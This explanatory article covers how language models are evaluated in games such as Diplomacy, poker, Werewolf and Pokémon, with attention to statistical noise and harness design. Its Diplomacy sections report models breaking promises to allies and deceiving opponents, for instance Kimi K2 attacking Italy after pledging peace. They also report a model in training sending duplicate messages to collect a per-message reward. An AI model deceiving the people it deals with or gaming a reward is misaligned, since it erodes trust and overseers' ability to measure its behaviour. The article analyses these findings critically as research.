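Adding the current board to the prompt kept a language model accurate late in a game of Go. This would help less in Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, because a player must also track what it has told six rivals and decide whether to stand by it.

### The rules and a sample agreement

The seven players control Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each let their owner maintain one army or fleet. *AI Diplomacy*, a contest between language models run by the media company Every, gives the standard rules, under which each power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which starts with four of each. The first power to own 18 centres wins.

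Players begin a turn by negotiating, in private or in public, and then secretly write orders that all take effect at once. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Every unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence. One unit alone cannot dislodge another, so players usually need allies. But no rule makes an ally keep a promise, which is why Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, describe long-term trust as potentially critical to success.

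*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden. Suppose Germany accepts and a Russian fleet holds Sweden. Germany then has to order `F SKA - SWE` (fleet in the Skagerrak to Sweden), and England has to order `F NWY S F SKA - SWE` (fleet in Norway supports that move). The attack succeeds with a strength of 2 against 1.

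To keep its word, England needs an accurate map that shows its fleet still in Norway and Norway bordering Sweden. Its plan must still include Germany holding Sweden. It has to remember the offer and notice if it has promised Russia the opposite in another conversation. Its order must also name the exact move that Germany makes. If England wrongly writes that the German fleet is coming from Denmark, the support has no effect and the attack fails at 1 against 1, which is the same result Germany would see if England had lied.

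### Cicero, a system built for Diplomacy

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which Meta built only for this game. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than once.

Cicero had a separate planner. According to Meta AI, it predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and this plan then controlled what a language model, trained on more than 40,000 human games, wrote. Cicero's messages were therefore based on moves it planned to make, though the plan could change after a message was sent. A general-purpose model writes the promise and the order as separate pieces of text, and nothing forces them to match.

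Wongkamjan and colleagues tested press claims that Cicero had mastered negotiation and trickery. They ran 24 games with people in 69 of the seats and copies of Cicero in the other 99. Cicero won 20 games. If it had been only as skilled as the people, it would have won about 14 on average, and 20 or more about 1% of the time, so it was probably the stronger player.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured honesty with a program that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the orders. They measured persuasion by recording each player's intended moves before the talks and counting how often a suggestion changed them.

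| Sender and receiver | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero apparently broke its word less often than people did and was less persuasive. The comparison of broken promises is uncertain because the program used to detect them missed 29% of the real cases, and only 51% of the messages it flagged were real broken commitments. Cicero's lower persuasiveness may partly reflect distrust of machines, since the players knew that a bot was taking part and could usually tell by the end of a game which powers it controlled.

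People also suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other (14.4% of messages against 7.1%). But their suspicions of each other were little more accurate than chance. Players marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages but caught only five of the lies, and random guessing would have caught about three.

### General-purpose models take over the seven powers

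In June 2025, Every launched its Diplomacy contest with 18 models. Its account describes OpenAI's o3 as scheming and Anthropic's Claude as often choosing peace over victory. The contest's makers wrote on Product Hunt that o3 had won by lying, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These descriptions are impressions from watching games, not measured rates.

Alex Duffy, who built the contest, also led the research paper on it, so the contest and the paper are not independent sources. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model they tested play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and games stopped at the end of the game year 1925.

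The harness describes the map in text, including the enemies and centres nearest each unit, and lists legal moves. It also supplies the model's goals, its private diary and its rating of each rival from enemy to ally. If a model does not answer within 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again and, if that fails, makes the unit hold. The model therefore loses a move, whereas a model that made repeated errors in the chess exhibition lost the game.

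The score is the sum of the years survived since 1900, the centres held at the end, and, for a winner, the years left before 1925. France scores 25 + 3 = 28 if it survives with its three original centres, and 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 if it wins in 1920 with 18 centres.

| Model playing France | Average score, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
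| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six are too close to rank, but they clearly did better than the bottom five. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost every game in the chess exhibition, came second and third. Diplomacy may suit them better, but the harness was also more forgiving and the opponents were weak.

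The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model, although the prompt listed the legal moves. If errors are independent, a player with eight units and a 10% error rate submits a fully valid set of orders only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Most models made more invalid orders per turn as they gained units. Some increase is expected with more orders to get wrong, but o3 showed almost none.

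Weaker models were also very passive. Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and a power that only holds cannot win. Duffy and colleagues revised the instructions three times. They first told models to support their own attacks, then called nearly every hold a wasted turn, and finally declared that holding never wins. Mistral Small's hold rate fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with the final prompt and three of ten with the original. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty.

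Much of the passivity therefore came from the prompt rather than a limit on ability. Duffy's later Every article, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, reports that GPT-5 also improved greatly with an aggressive prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4 was competitive without one.

Models sometimes did better with less information. Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the prompt left out orders from earlier turns, which seemed to influence its new ones. In chess, by contrast, showing past moves reduced blunders.

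### How often models broke promises

Duffy and colleagues checked whether four of the models kept their promises, using eight games for each model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises in the model's messages, and another judged whether the model's orders that turn had kept them. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, because that figure is a share of all messages, and most of those messages contained no promise.

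| Share of promises broken | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality: staying out of a conflict | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Defence: not attacking, or protecting | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Offence: attacking together | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support: backing another unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, since they break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But a player that meant to keep its promises and made mistakes writing orders would produce the same pattern, because a promise of support requires one exact order, while a promise of neutrality can be kept by doing nothing. The harness makes the support order particularly hard to write, because its list of possible orders includes support for the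 player's own units but not for another power's, and the prompt tells the model to work those out itself.

The differences between models in the easier categories are better evidence of intent. Breaking a non-aggression pact usually takes an attack. Kimi K2 broke 49.3% of its defence promises, compared with 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kimi K2 also made more promises of joint attack, but this explains little of its high overall rate of broken promises, which would still have been about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises. Its rate varied less from game to game than those of the other three models.

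The labels are uncertain. The first judge's instructions counted phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements, so a proposal that the other power ignored could be labeled a broken promise. The second judge looked only at the orders for the current turn, even if the promise concerned a later one. For each broken promise, it also had to choose pressure, opportunism, strategy or chaos as the context, or leave the context blank, so it had no category for an honest mistake.

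In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o run at three different temperature settings agreed with itself 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.5, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. The check also could not reveal an error that GPT-4o makes at every setting. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. When three experts labelled negotiation tactics in 128 Diplomacy messages for Li and colleagues, their agreement averaged 0.678 on a similar scale.

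### Forgetting, misreading and betrayal

A model that breaks a promise may have forgotten it, misread the board or decided to betray its partner. Each cause should leave different evidence in the game's record.

| Cause | Private notes before the orders | Orders | Messages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The promise is missing or garbled | Valid, but unrelated to the promise | Surprise at the complaint, or the same offer again |
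| Misread board | The model intends to keep the promise | Invalid, ineffective or aimed at the wrong province | A claim to have kept the promise |
| Deliberate betrayal | The model records the promise and plans to break it | Valid, and harmful to the partner | An excuse, a threat or silence |

The harness of Duffy and colleagues collects all three kinds of evidence. After the talks, it prompts the model to summarise the agreements and state whether it intends to fulfil them, with a warning that the full negotiation log will not be available when it writes its orders. The model can therefore lose a promise within a single turn by leaving it out of the summary, long before it would face the memory problems of runs with thousands of steps.

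Asking about intentions helps researchers, but it also reminds the model every turn that it could break its word. The standard prompt tells models to pursue world domination and expand aggressively. Duffy and colleagues correctly describe betrayal as emerging without special training, but the instructions encouraged it.

A model's notes can show its plan without showing why it broke a promise. In one game, Kimi K2, as France, demanded that Italy withdraw two armies and offered "peace with a secure Italian boot". Italy complied. Three turns later, France attacked Rome from Tuscany. Kimi K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy and that taking Rome would disrupt the south. The attack was clearly deliberate, and the model had read the board correctly. But the published passage does not mention the agreement, so Kimi K2 may have remembered and ignored it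 or lost track of it.

Messages are even weaker evidence, because a player caught in a betrayal can claim to have mistyped an order. Wongkamjan and colleagues also point out that a player may honestly change its plan and fail to tell its partner. Sometimes the partners understood the alliance differently from the start. Even Kimi K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model gave a rival the same rating that the rival gave them only 60–70% of the time.

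Training can also distort private notes. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yan, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy with a small reward for each message it sent. The model learned to send duplicate messages, then began writing duplicate diary entries, although these earned no reward. In a second training run, which failed to improve, they found that the model had not learned to use the command that ends a phase, a problem that would have looked like poor strategy from the scores alone.

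Yan and colleagues also had language models summarise the games and propose how behaviour changed during training. One proposal was a change in how often the model offered pacts to powers it was secretly planning to attack. Giving other models this proposal did not reliably help them tell early samples of play from late ones (*p* = 0.65). The test does not refute the proposal, because the 250-token samples were too short to show most betrayals, but even a plausible summary of a transcript needs checking.

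Replaying a single turn could better separate the causes of broken promises. Duffy and colleagues built a tool that repeats one turn 30 to 120 times under changed conditions, and used it to study prompts and persuasion. An experimenter could replay a turn with the promise restated just before the model writes its orders. If the model then keeps the promise more often, forgetting was part of the problem. Listing the supports available for allied units would test for misreading, and removing the gain from an attack would test for betrayal.

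The rules of a game can also help distinguish errors from betrayals. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, the software enforces ceasefires for three turns. Ordinary attacks during a ceasefire fail and count as illegal actions. Such an attack gains nothing, so it is more likely to be an error than a betrayal.

### Why seven-player results are noisy

A player's result in Diplomacy depends heavily on which power it controls. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play itself 180 times, France finished with 2.8 more centres than Russia on average. The most helpful form of communication added only 0.2 centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. A model assigned France more often by chance could therefore look much stronger than an equally good rival.

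Opponents and alliances add more noise. If Austria collapses early, its neighbours gain centres however well they play, and a model may survive only because two enemies quarrel. Wins are also rare. If no games are drawn, each of seven equal players wins about three games in 20. A player twice as likely to win as each of its rivals would average five wins in 20, but a player no better than its rivals would win five or more about 15% of the time.

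Duffy and colleagues removed some of this noise by always testing models as France against the same opponents. This makes the comparison fairer but narrower, since it mainly shows how well a model exploits weak players from a good starting position. Even so, the margin of error for o3 implies that its score in a single game typically differed from its average by about 7 points, more than the gap between first and seventh place. Measuring the difference between o3 and Kimi K2 to within 0.6 points would take about 1,300 games with each model. At the paper's prices, the o3 games alone would cost roughly $16,000.

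Small samples also make the results hard to explain. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages (*p* = 0.021) but by only 0.65 in games with them (*p* = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's lead was smaller with messages because its good relationships made it less likely to attack friendly powers. But the 2.45-point difference between the two leads is well within the noise and may be due to chance.

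The same problem affects the claim that Kimi K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. The evidence for submission is a game in which Kimi K2, playing Turkey, gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia for a ceasefire and soon lost everything. Turkey's position differed from that of France when it attacked Italy, so the opponent's strength may not explain the change in behaviour.

A better prompt can raise a model's average score but make its results less repeatable. Yan and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3 model, playing France, ten hints drawn from their training analysis. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, but the standard deviation rose from 2.2 to 8.1. The paper reports ten games per condition and a *p*-value of 0.006 for the improvement, but the published averages and standard deviations give that *p*-value only if each condition had twenty games. With ten, *p* is between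 0.05 and 0.07. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the evidence for the increase in spread is much stronger than the evidence for the increase in the average.

*Agent Island*, a different multiplayer game of cooperation and persuasion, shows that larger samples are possible. It ranks 49 models from 999 games and reports the uncertainty in each model's skill. GPT-5.5 leads by a wide margin.

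There is little evidence on the newest models in Diplomacy itself. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated list from a company that sells tests, puts Gemini 3 Pro at 60% and o3 at 58%. It uses each model's best public result, which favours models with more attempts, and does not give the number of games. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests two GPT-6 models on records of human Diplomacy games. Its main experiments use games without messages, so they cannot show whether these models keep their promises.

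## Poker and Werewolf: telling luck from inconsistent play

Poker results depend partly on the cards, just as Diplomacy results depend partly on which power a model controls and who its neighbours are. Game Arena uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards are revealed in stages. Between stages, players can bet up to all their chips. A player wins the pot by holding the better hand or by making the opponent fold.

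Chance can make a steady poker player look bad and an erratic one look good. Someone who bets everything on a pair of aces against a pair of kings has made the right choice but still loses about 18% of the time. An erratic player can bet everything on a weak hand and win with the last card. A chess engine can find the move that lost a game, but a poker bet is harder to judge because its quality depends on every hand the opponent might hold and how the opponent would play each one.

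Playing the same hand in different ways can be correct. If a player bets the size of the pot in the last round of betting, the opponent has to pay that amount to win twice as much, so calling breaks even when one such bet in three is a bluff. Bluffing much more or less often than that gives the opponent a profitable reply. A good player therefore sometimes bets a weak hand and sometimes gives it up, and a test that counted every such difference as inconsistency would penalise correct play.

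### How many hands it takes

Poker players measure winnings in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. SpinGPT, a language model trained for poker, won 13.4 bb/100 over 30,000 hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, according to Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*. The 95% margin of error was 12.9 bb/100, which implies that its results over 100 hands had a standard deviation of about 114 big blinds (12.9 × √300 / 1.96), more than eight times its average winnings.

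With that spread, an 80% chance of detecting a true edge *e* at the usual 5% significance level requires 100 × (2.8 × 114 / *e*)² hands.

| True edge (bb/100) | Hands needed | Chance that the better player is behind after 10,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,100 | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 25,500 | 4% |
| 10 | 102,000 | 19% |
| 5 | 408,000 | 33% |
| 1 | 10.2 million | 46% |

The spread also depends on the players. A player that often bets everything on a whim makes results more variable, so evaluating it takes more hands.

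Press reports tend to ignore these margins. In PokerBattle, a contest separate from Game Arena, nine general-purpose models played poker with a $20 big blind. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's victory to "the most consistent game". SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that o3 gained $36,691 over 3,799 hands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained $33,641. If results varied as much as SpinGPT's, luck would typically shift a player's total by about $14,000 over that many hands. o3 probably played better than its opponents overall, but its $3,050 lead over Claude is no evidence that it played better than Claude, let alone more consistently.

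### Replaying the same cards

Testers can remove part of the luck by dealing the same cards twice with the seats exchanged. Suppose player A holds aces against B's kings and wins 60 big blinds. In the replay, B holds the aces and wins 45. A finishes 15 big blinds ahead even though each player held the aces once. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for AI players, deals hands in pairs like this. Exchanging seats also cancels any advantage of position. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) proved that the dealer has a significant advantage in a related game with fixed bet sizes.

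Some luck remains, because a random bluff may work in one hand and fail in its replay. Game Arena mirrors its deals, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, measured the benefit. Treating the two mirrored matches as a pair narrowed the uncertainty intervals for poker to 90% of their former width. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 23% more hands (1/0.9² = 1.23). The benefit might be larger if the ratings used the number of chips won, but they are based only on who won each 100-hand match.

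### Game Arena's poker contest

The top eight models on Game Arena's poker leaderboard played a streamed knockout on 2–4 February 2026, according to the schedule that Kelly published. The leaderboard is based on far more play, 900,000 hands according to the title of an interview by the poker professional Liv Boeree, relayed in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026). That would fit ten models playing 20,000 hands per pairing, the maximum in Game Arena's later schedule. Without mirroring, 20,000 hands leave a margin of error of about ±16 bb/100 for one pairing. A model's 180,000 hands against all nine opponents would reduce this to about ±5.

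By 8 October 2026, 28 models had played about three million hands. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating (439), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (417) and GPT-5.5 (412). The top two models' rating intervals overlap, and the gap between their ratings implies that Astra would win only 53% of their matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest chess players among language models, came second to last.

A 100-hand match cost about $35 on average. At that price, detecting an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands between two models would cost roughly $140,000 without mirroring.

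Individual decisions can reveal errors much sooner than winnings can. TechRadar reports that most models in PokerBattle handled the game well but had trouble with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic. For *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, Silver asked o3 to simulate a hand with eight players and found almost everything in it wrong. The model had to deal the cards and track the whole table, which is harder than choosing one action when the harness supplies the state. *Poker Arena* had seven models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. It counts chips and also rates nine aspects of play, including bet sizing and use of position.

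A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether its bet is sound. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin et al. (2026) trained models to imitate good play and rewarded individual steps. The style of the models' written reasoning improved, but their play was still not accurate enough by game-theoretic standards. Lin et al. then had the model consult an external poker solver.

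### Werewolf: claims, votes and roles

In Werewolf, players hide roles instead of cards. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) uses eight players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. Under the usual rules, the Werewolves choose a victim each night, the Doctor protects one player, and the Seer learns one player's role. By day, the survivors debate and vote someone out. The villagers' side wins by removing both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

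Luck matters in Werewolf too. If every daytime elimination were random and the Doctor never saved anyone, the villagers' side would still win about 23% of games. A player who reasons perfectly can lose because its teammates vote badly. A player's role also affects its win rate. In *Carrot Parsnip*, a small test of the same kind, Llama 4 Maverick won 16 of 50 games in one role and 38 of 50 in the other. Three of the other four models also did much better in the second role, so most of that gap probably comes from the game rather than the model.

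In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard. Kelly writes that both models could spot conflicts between what other players claimed publicly and how they voted. Spotting such conflicts is a different skill from avoiding them in one's own play, and Kelly doesn't report how often the models did either.

A mismatch between a player's claims and its votes can have different causes depending on its role. A Werewolf may defend its partner in the debate and then vote against it to look innocent. An ordinary Villager has no secret to protect, so if it names one suspect and votes for another, it has either changed its mind or lost track of the discussion. The harness records every role, so an experimenter could compare how often a model's claims and votes conflict in each one. If they conflicted as often when the model was a Villager as when it was a Werewolf,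 error would be a more likely cause than deception.

The leaderboard ranks models by an "equilibrium rating", probably the method of Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, shows that Elo ratings are sensitive to redundant entries. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, all three score 50%. Adding three copies of B, which draw with B and with each other, raises A's average to 80% and lowers C's to 20%, though no model plays differently. An equilibrium rating scores each model against a mix of models in which no player could do better by choosing differently. In this example the mix gives a third of the weight to A, a third to C, and a third to B and its copies combined, so every model still scores 50%.

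### Ten games on one scale

Plomecka and colleagues combine ten games into one ranking of 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Werewolf is not among them.

| Game | What players do | Highest-rated model | Rating gap, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate the king | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 |
| Checkers | Capture or block all opposing pieces | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,375 |
| Lines of Action | Join their pieces into one group | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,274 |
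| Four in a Row | Line up four tokens | Gemini 4 Carbon | 995 |
| Dots and Boxes | Close squares on a grid | Claude Fable 5.2 | 907 |
| Word Association | Give a partner one-word clues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 706 |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides without seeing the opponent's stones | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 544 |
| Coin Game | Collect coins with a partner, without talking | GPT-5.5 | 514 |
| Poker | Play 100 hands per match | GPT-6 Astra | 439 |
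| Bargaining | Divide items whose value to the other player is secret | Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 |

The rating gaps between models are widest in the five games with no hidden information. Hidden information and chance bring ratings closer together by making upsets more common, and frequent draws have the same effect on ratings in Bargaining and the Coin Game. A narrow gap therefore doesn't mean that the models are nearly equal in skill.

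The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player twice as strong as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Converting each player's strength γ to a rating *R* = 400 log₁₀ γ gives the Elo formula, and the stronger player here is rated about 120 points higher. Plomecka and colleagues fit the strengths by maximum likelihood, weighting each result by one over the number of results in its game so that every game counts equally.

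This model has no term for steadiness, which, as *Ludometrics* (2018) explains, amounts to assuming that every player's performance varies equally around its skill. Suppose a steady player beats a weak opponent 95% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time, while an erratic player manages 80% and 20%. If each plays the two opponents equally often, they have the same total score and get the same rating.

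Plomecka and colleagues estimate margins of error with a bootstrap. They refit the ratings 500 times, each time on a new set of matches drawn at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval, which is about 14 points wide on average. The interval accounts for luck in the matches but not for the choice of games or the harness. When the team retested eight models with an updated harness, the models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points.

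A scheduler reduces the number of matches between models whose order is already fairly certain. It uses the ratings so far to estimate the confidence *q* that a pair is in the right order. Once *q* passes 0.95, it multiplies the pair's target number of matches by 1 − (20(*q* − 0.95))³, so at *q* = 0.98 it keeps 78 matches out of 100. The suite needed 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, a reduction of 61.7%. This slightly overstates the reduction because the scheduler counted each match in the two team games as four results, but the reduction in the other eight games alone was 61.9%.

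Plomecka and colleagues also replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games. With 1,462 games, it put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when they spread the same number of games evenly.

Playing fewer matches between unevenly rated models makes rare failures harder to see, even though these pairings would best distinguish a steady player from an erratic one. When two models' ratings in a game were at least 400 points apart, they played only about seven matches on average. A strong model that collapsed in one match out of 20 would get through seven without a collapse 70% of the time.

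### What the combined ranking conceals

The table shows some models' combined ratings and their ranks in four of the games. The poker data end in October, before the top three models could take part.

| Model | Combined rating (95% interval) | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Poker (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 (416–432) | 1 | 39 | 1 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 (354–368) | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
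| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 (349–364) | 8 | 1 | 3 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 (306–321) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 (277–290) | 9 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 (242–254) | 26 | 7 | 30 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 228 (222–234) | 7 | 13 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 (216–228) | 13 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 (140–154) | 38 | 23 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 104 (96–111) | 25 | 38 | 29 | 7 |

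Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined ranking by 63 points but is last of 39 at Dots and Boxes. The ratings imply that it would beat Claude Fable 5.2 about 60% of the time overall but lose to it more than 99% of the time at Dots and Boxes. Plomecka and colleagues do not explain the result. Carbon wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn at Dots and Boxes, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may have run into a time or length limit rather than played badly. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* describes a way to tell these apart by scoring how well a model avoids timeouts and repeated invalid moves separately from how often it wins the games that finish properly.

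Plomecka and colleagues supplement the ranking with skill profiles, but Carbon's failure at Dots and Boxes isn't visible in these either. Fifteen researchers rated the games they knew from 0 to 5 on how much each demands planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, understanding other players, and language. A model's score for each skill is its average margin over other models, with each game weighted by its rating for that skill. Dots and Boxes got a 4 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, but Carbon's other results outweigh its result there, so it is still at the top end of the pool on all six skills.

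Similar overall results can hide large differences between games, as they did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were less than four points apart in the first release of the ranking. Over 378 matches against each other, Opus won 170, Sol won 169, and 39 were draws. But Opus won 54 of 68 matches in checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, while Sol won all eight chess games and 118 of 200 poker matches. In a sample of 2,000 poker hands, Opus also bet or raised more often, in 49.6% of its actions compared with 29.4% for Sol.

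A single ranking also cannot represent a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model rates all three equally and predicts 50% for every match. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) found that most of the real games it analysed deviate significantly from the model's assumptions.

Combining rankings from different games can create a cycle even when each game has a clear order. In chess, the order from highest rating to lowest is Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5. In Dots and Boxes it is Opus, Gemini, Sol, and in poker it is Sol, Opus, Gemini. So Gemini is ahead of Sol in two of the three games, Sol is ahead of Opus in two, and Opus is ahead of Gemini in two. The same cycle appears across all nine games that the three models share, by 5–4, 5–4 and 6–3, though some of the gaps are within the noise.

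## Runs of thousands of steps: Pokémon and a simulated shop

A poker match in Game Arena ends after 100 hands, and each hand starts with new cards. A playthrough of the video game Pokémon takes tens of thousands of actions, and a simulated year of shopkeeping takes thousands of messages, and nothing resets along the way. These runs produce far more text than a model's context can hold, so the model has to rely on notes and summaries from earlier in the run. A mistake can persist in those notes as well as in the game.

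### Playing Pokémon one screen at a time

Experimenters have mostly used Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical games for the Game Boy. The player explores a region on foot, catches creatures, trains them in battles, earns badges by beating eight "gym leaders", and defeats a final group of opponents to become champion. Individual actions are easy, but many goals require completing others first. To clear a small tree from a path, for example, the player has to get the Cut move on a ship, catch a creature that can learn it, add the creature to the team, and teach it the move. Most mistakes only delay the player. If the whole team faints, the player loses half its money and returns to a healing centre.

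On each turn, the harness takes a screenshot, reads data such as the player's position from the game's memory, and sends both to the model. The model replies with button presses, which the harness carries out. When the record of past turns grows too long, a summary replaces it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) compared several versions of Claude on Pokémon Red. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. *Have you ever wondered if an AI chatbot can play Pokémon?*, written during Claude 3.7 Sonnet's public run on the streaming site Twitch, reports that the model had been stuck in Mt. Moon, an early cave, for over 18.5 hours. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Anthropic had not trained Claude to play the game, though the model had some knowledge of it, including the order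 of the gym leaders.

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began a similar stream of Pokémon Blue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model finished the game after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A second run, which began on 22 May, took 406.5 hours.

### Why the finishing times cannot rank the models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed far behind Gemini. At one point during Gemini's first run, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, and Gemini had got much further. But the two harnesses gave the models different kinds of help:

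| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | David Hershey of Anthropic | Joel Zhang |
| Text added to the screenshot | Some data from the game's memory, such as coordinates | Detailed labels for the surroundings, such as water, grass and exits |
| Map | No automatic map; Claude can note locations | Automatic map of explored areas, with a count of visits to each tile |
| Finding a route | A navigation tool | A second copy of Gemini that works out a path by reasoning |
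| Memory | A "knowledge base" that Claude edits, plus summaries | Summaries every 100 turns, compressed again every 1,000, plus a list of goals |
| Other helpers | A copy of Claude that criticises the knowledge base | A copy of Gemini that criticises play every 25 turns, and another for boulder puzzles |

The text labels probably mattered a lot, because both models read the game's screen poorly. When Zhang removed the images for part of a run, Gemini played about as well as before. The automatic map also showed Gemini which parts of a cave it had already searched, while Claude had to keep track of this in its notes. Claude's navigation tool, however, gave it an advantage over Gemini.

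In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks viewers not to treat the runs as a benchmark. Zhang was still developing the harness during the first run and occasionally intervened. For example, Zhang added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road, a cave late in the game, and was making slow progress on the others.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell why Gemini's time halved in the second run. That run used a newer version of the model and a different prompt, and it had all the tools from the start. In the Safari Zone, where the player has only 500 steps per visit to find two required items, Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second. Each set of conditions was tested only once, so luck could account for part of either improvement.

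Google's report also includes a fairer comparison, because both models used the same harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed more actions than Gemini 2.5 Pro to reach its goals and often failed to find even simple paths.

Claude has since finished Pokémon Red as well. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* credits Claude Opus 4.7 with this, using a harness that had gained two more tools. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic showed a run in which the model used only the image on the screen. Progress with less help is better evidence of a stronger model than a faster time is, because the harness cannot account for the improvement.

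### False beliefs in the notes

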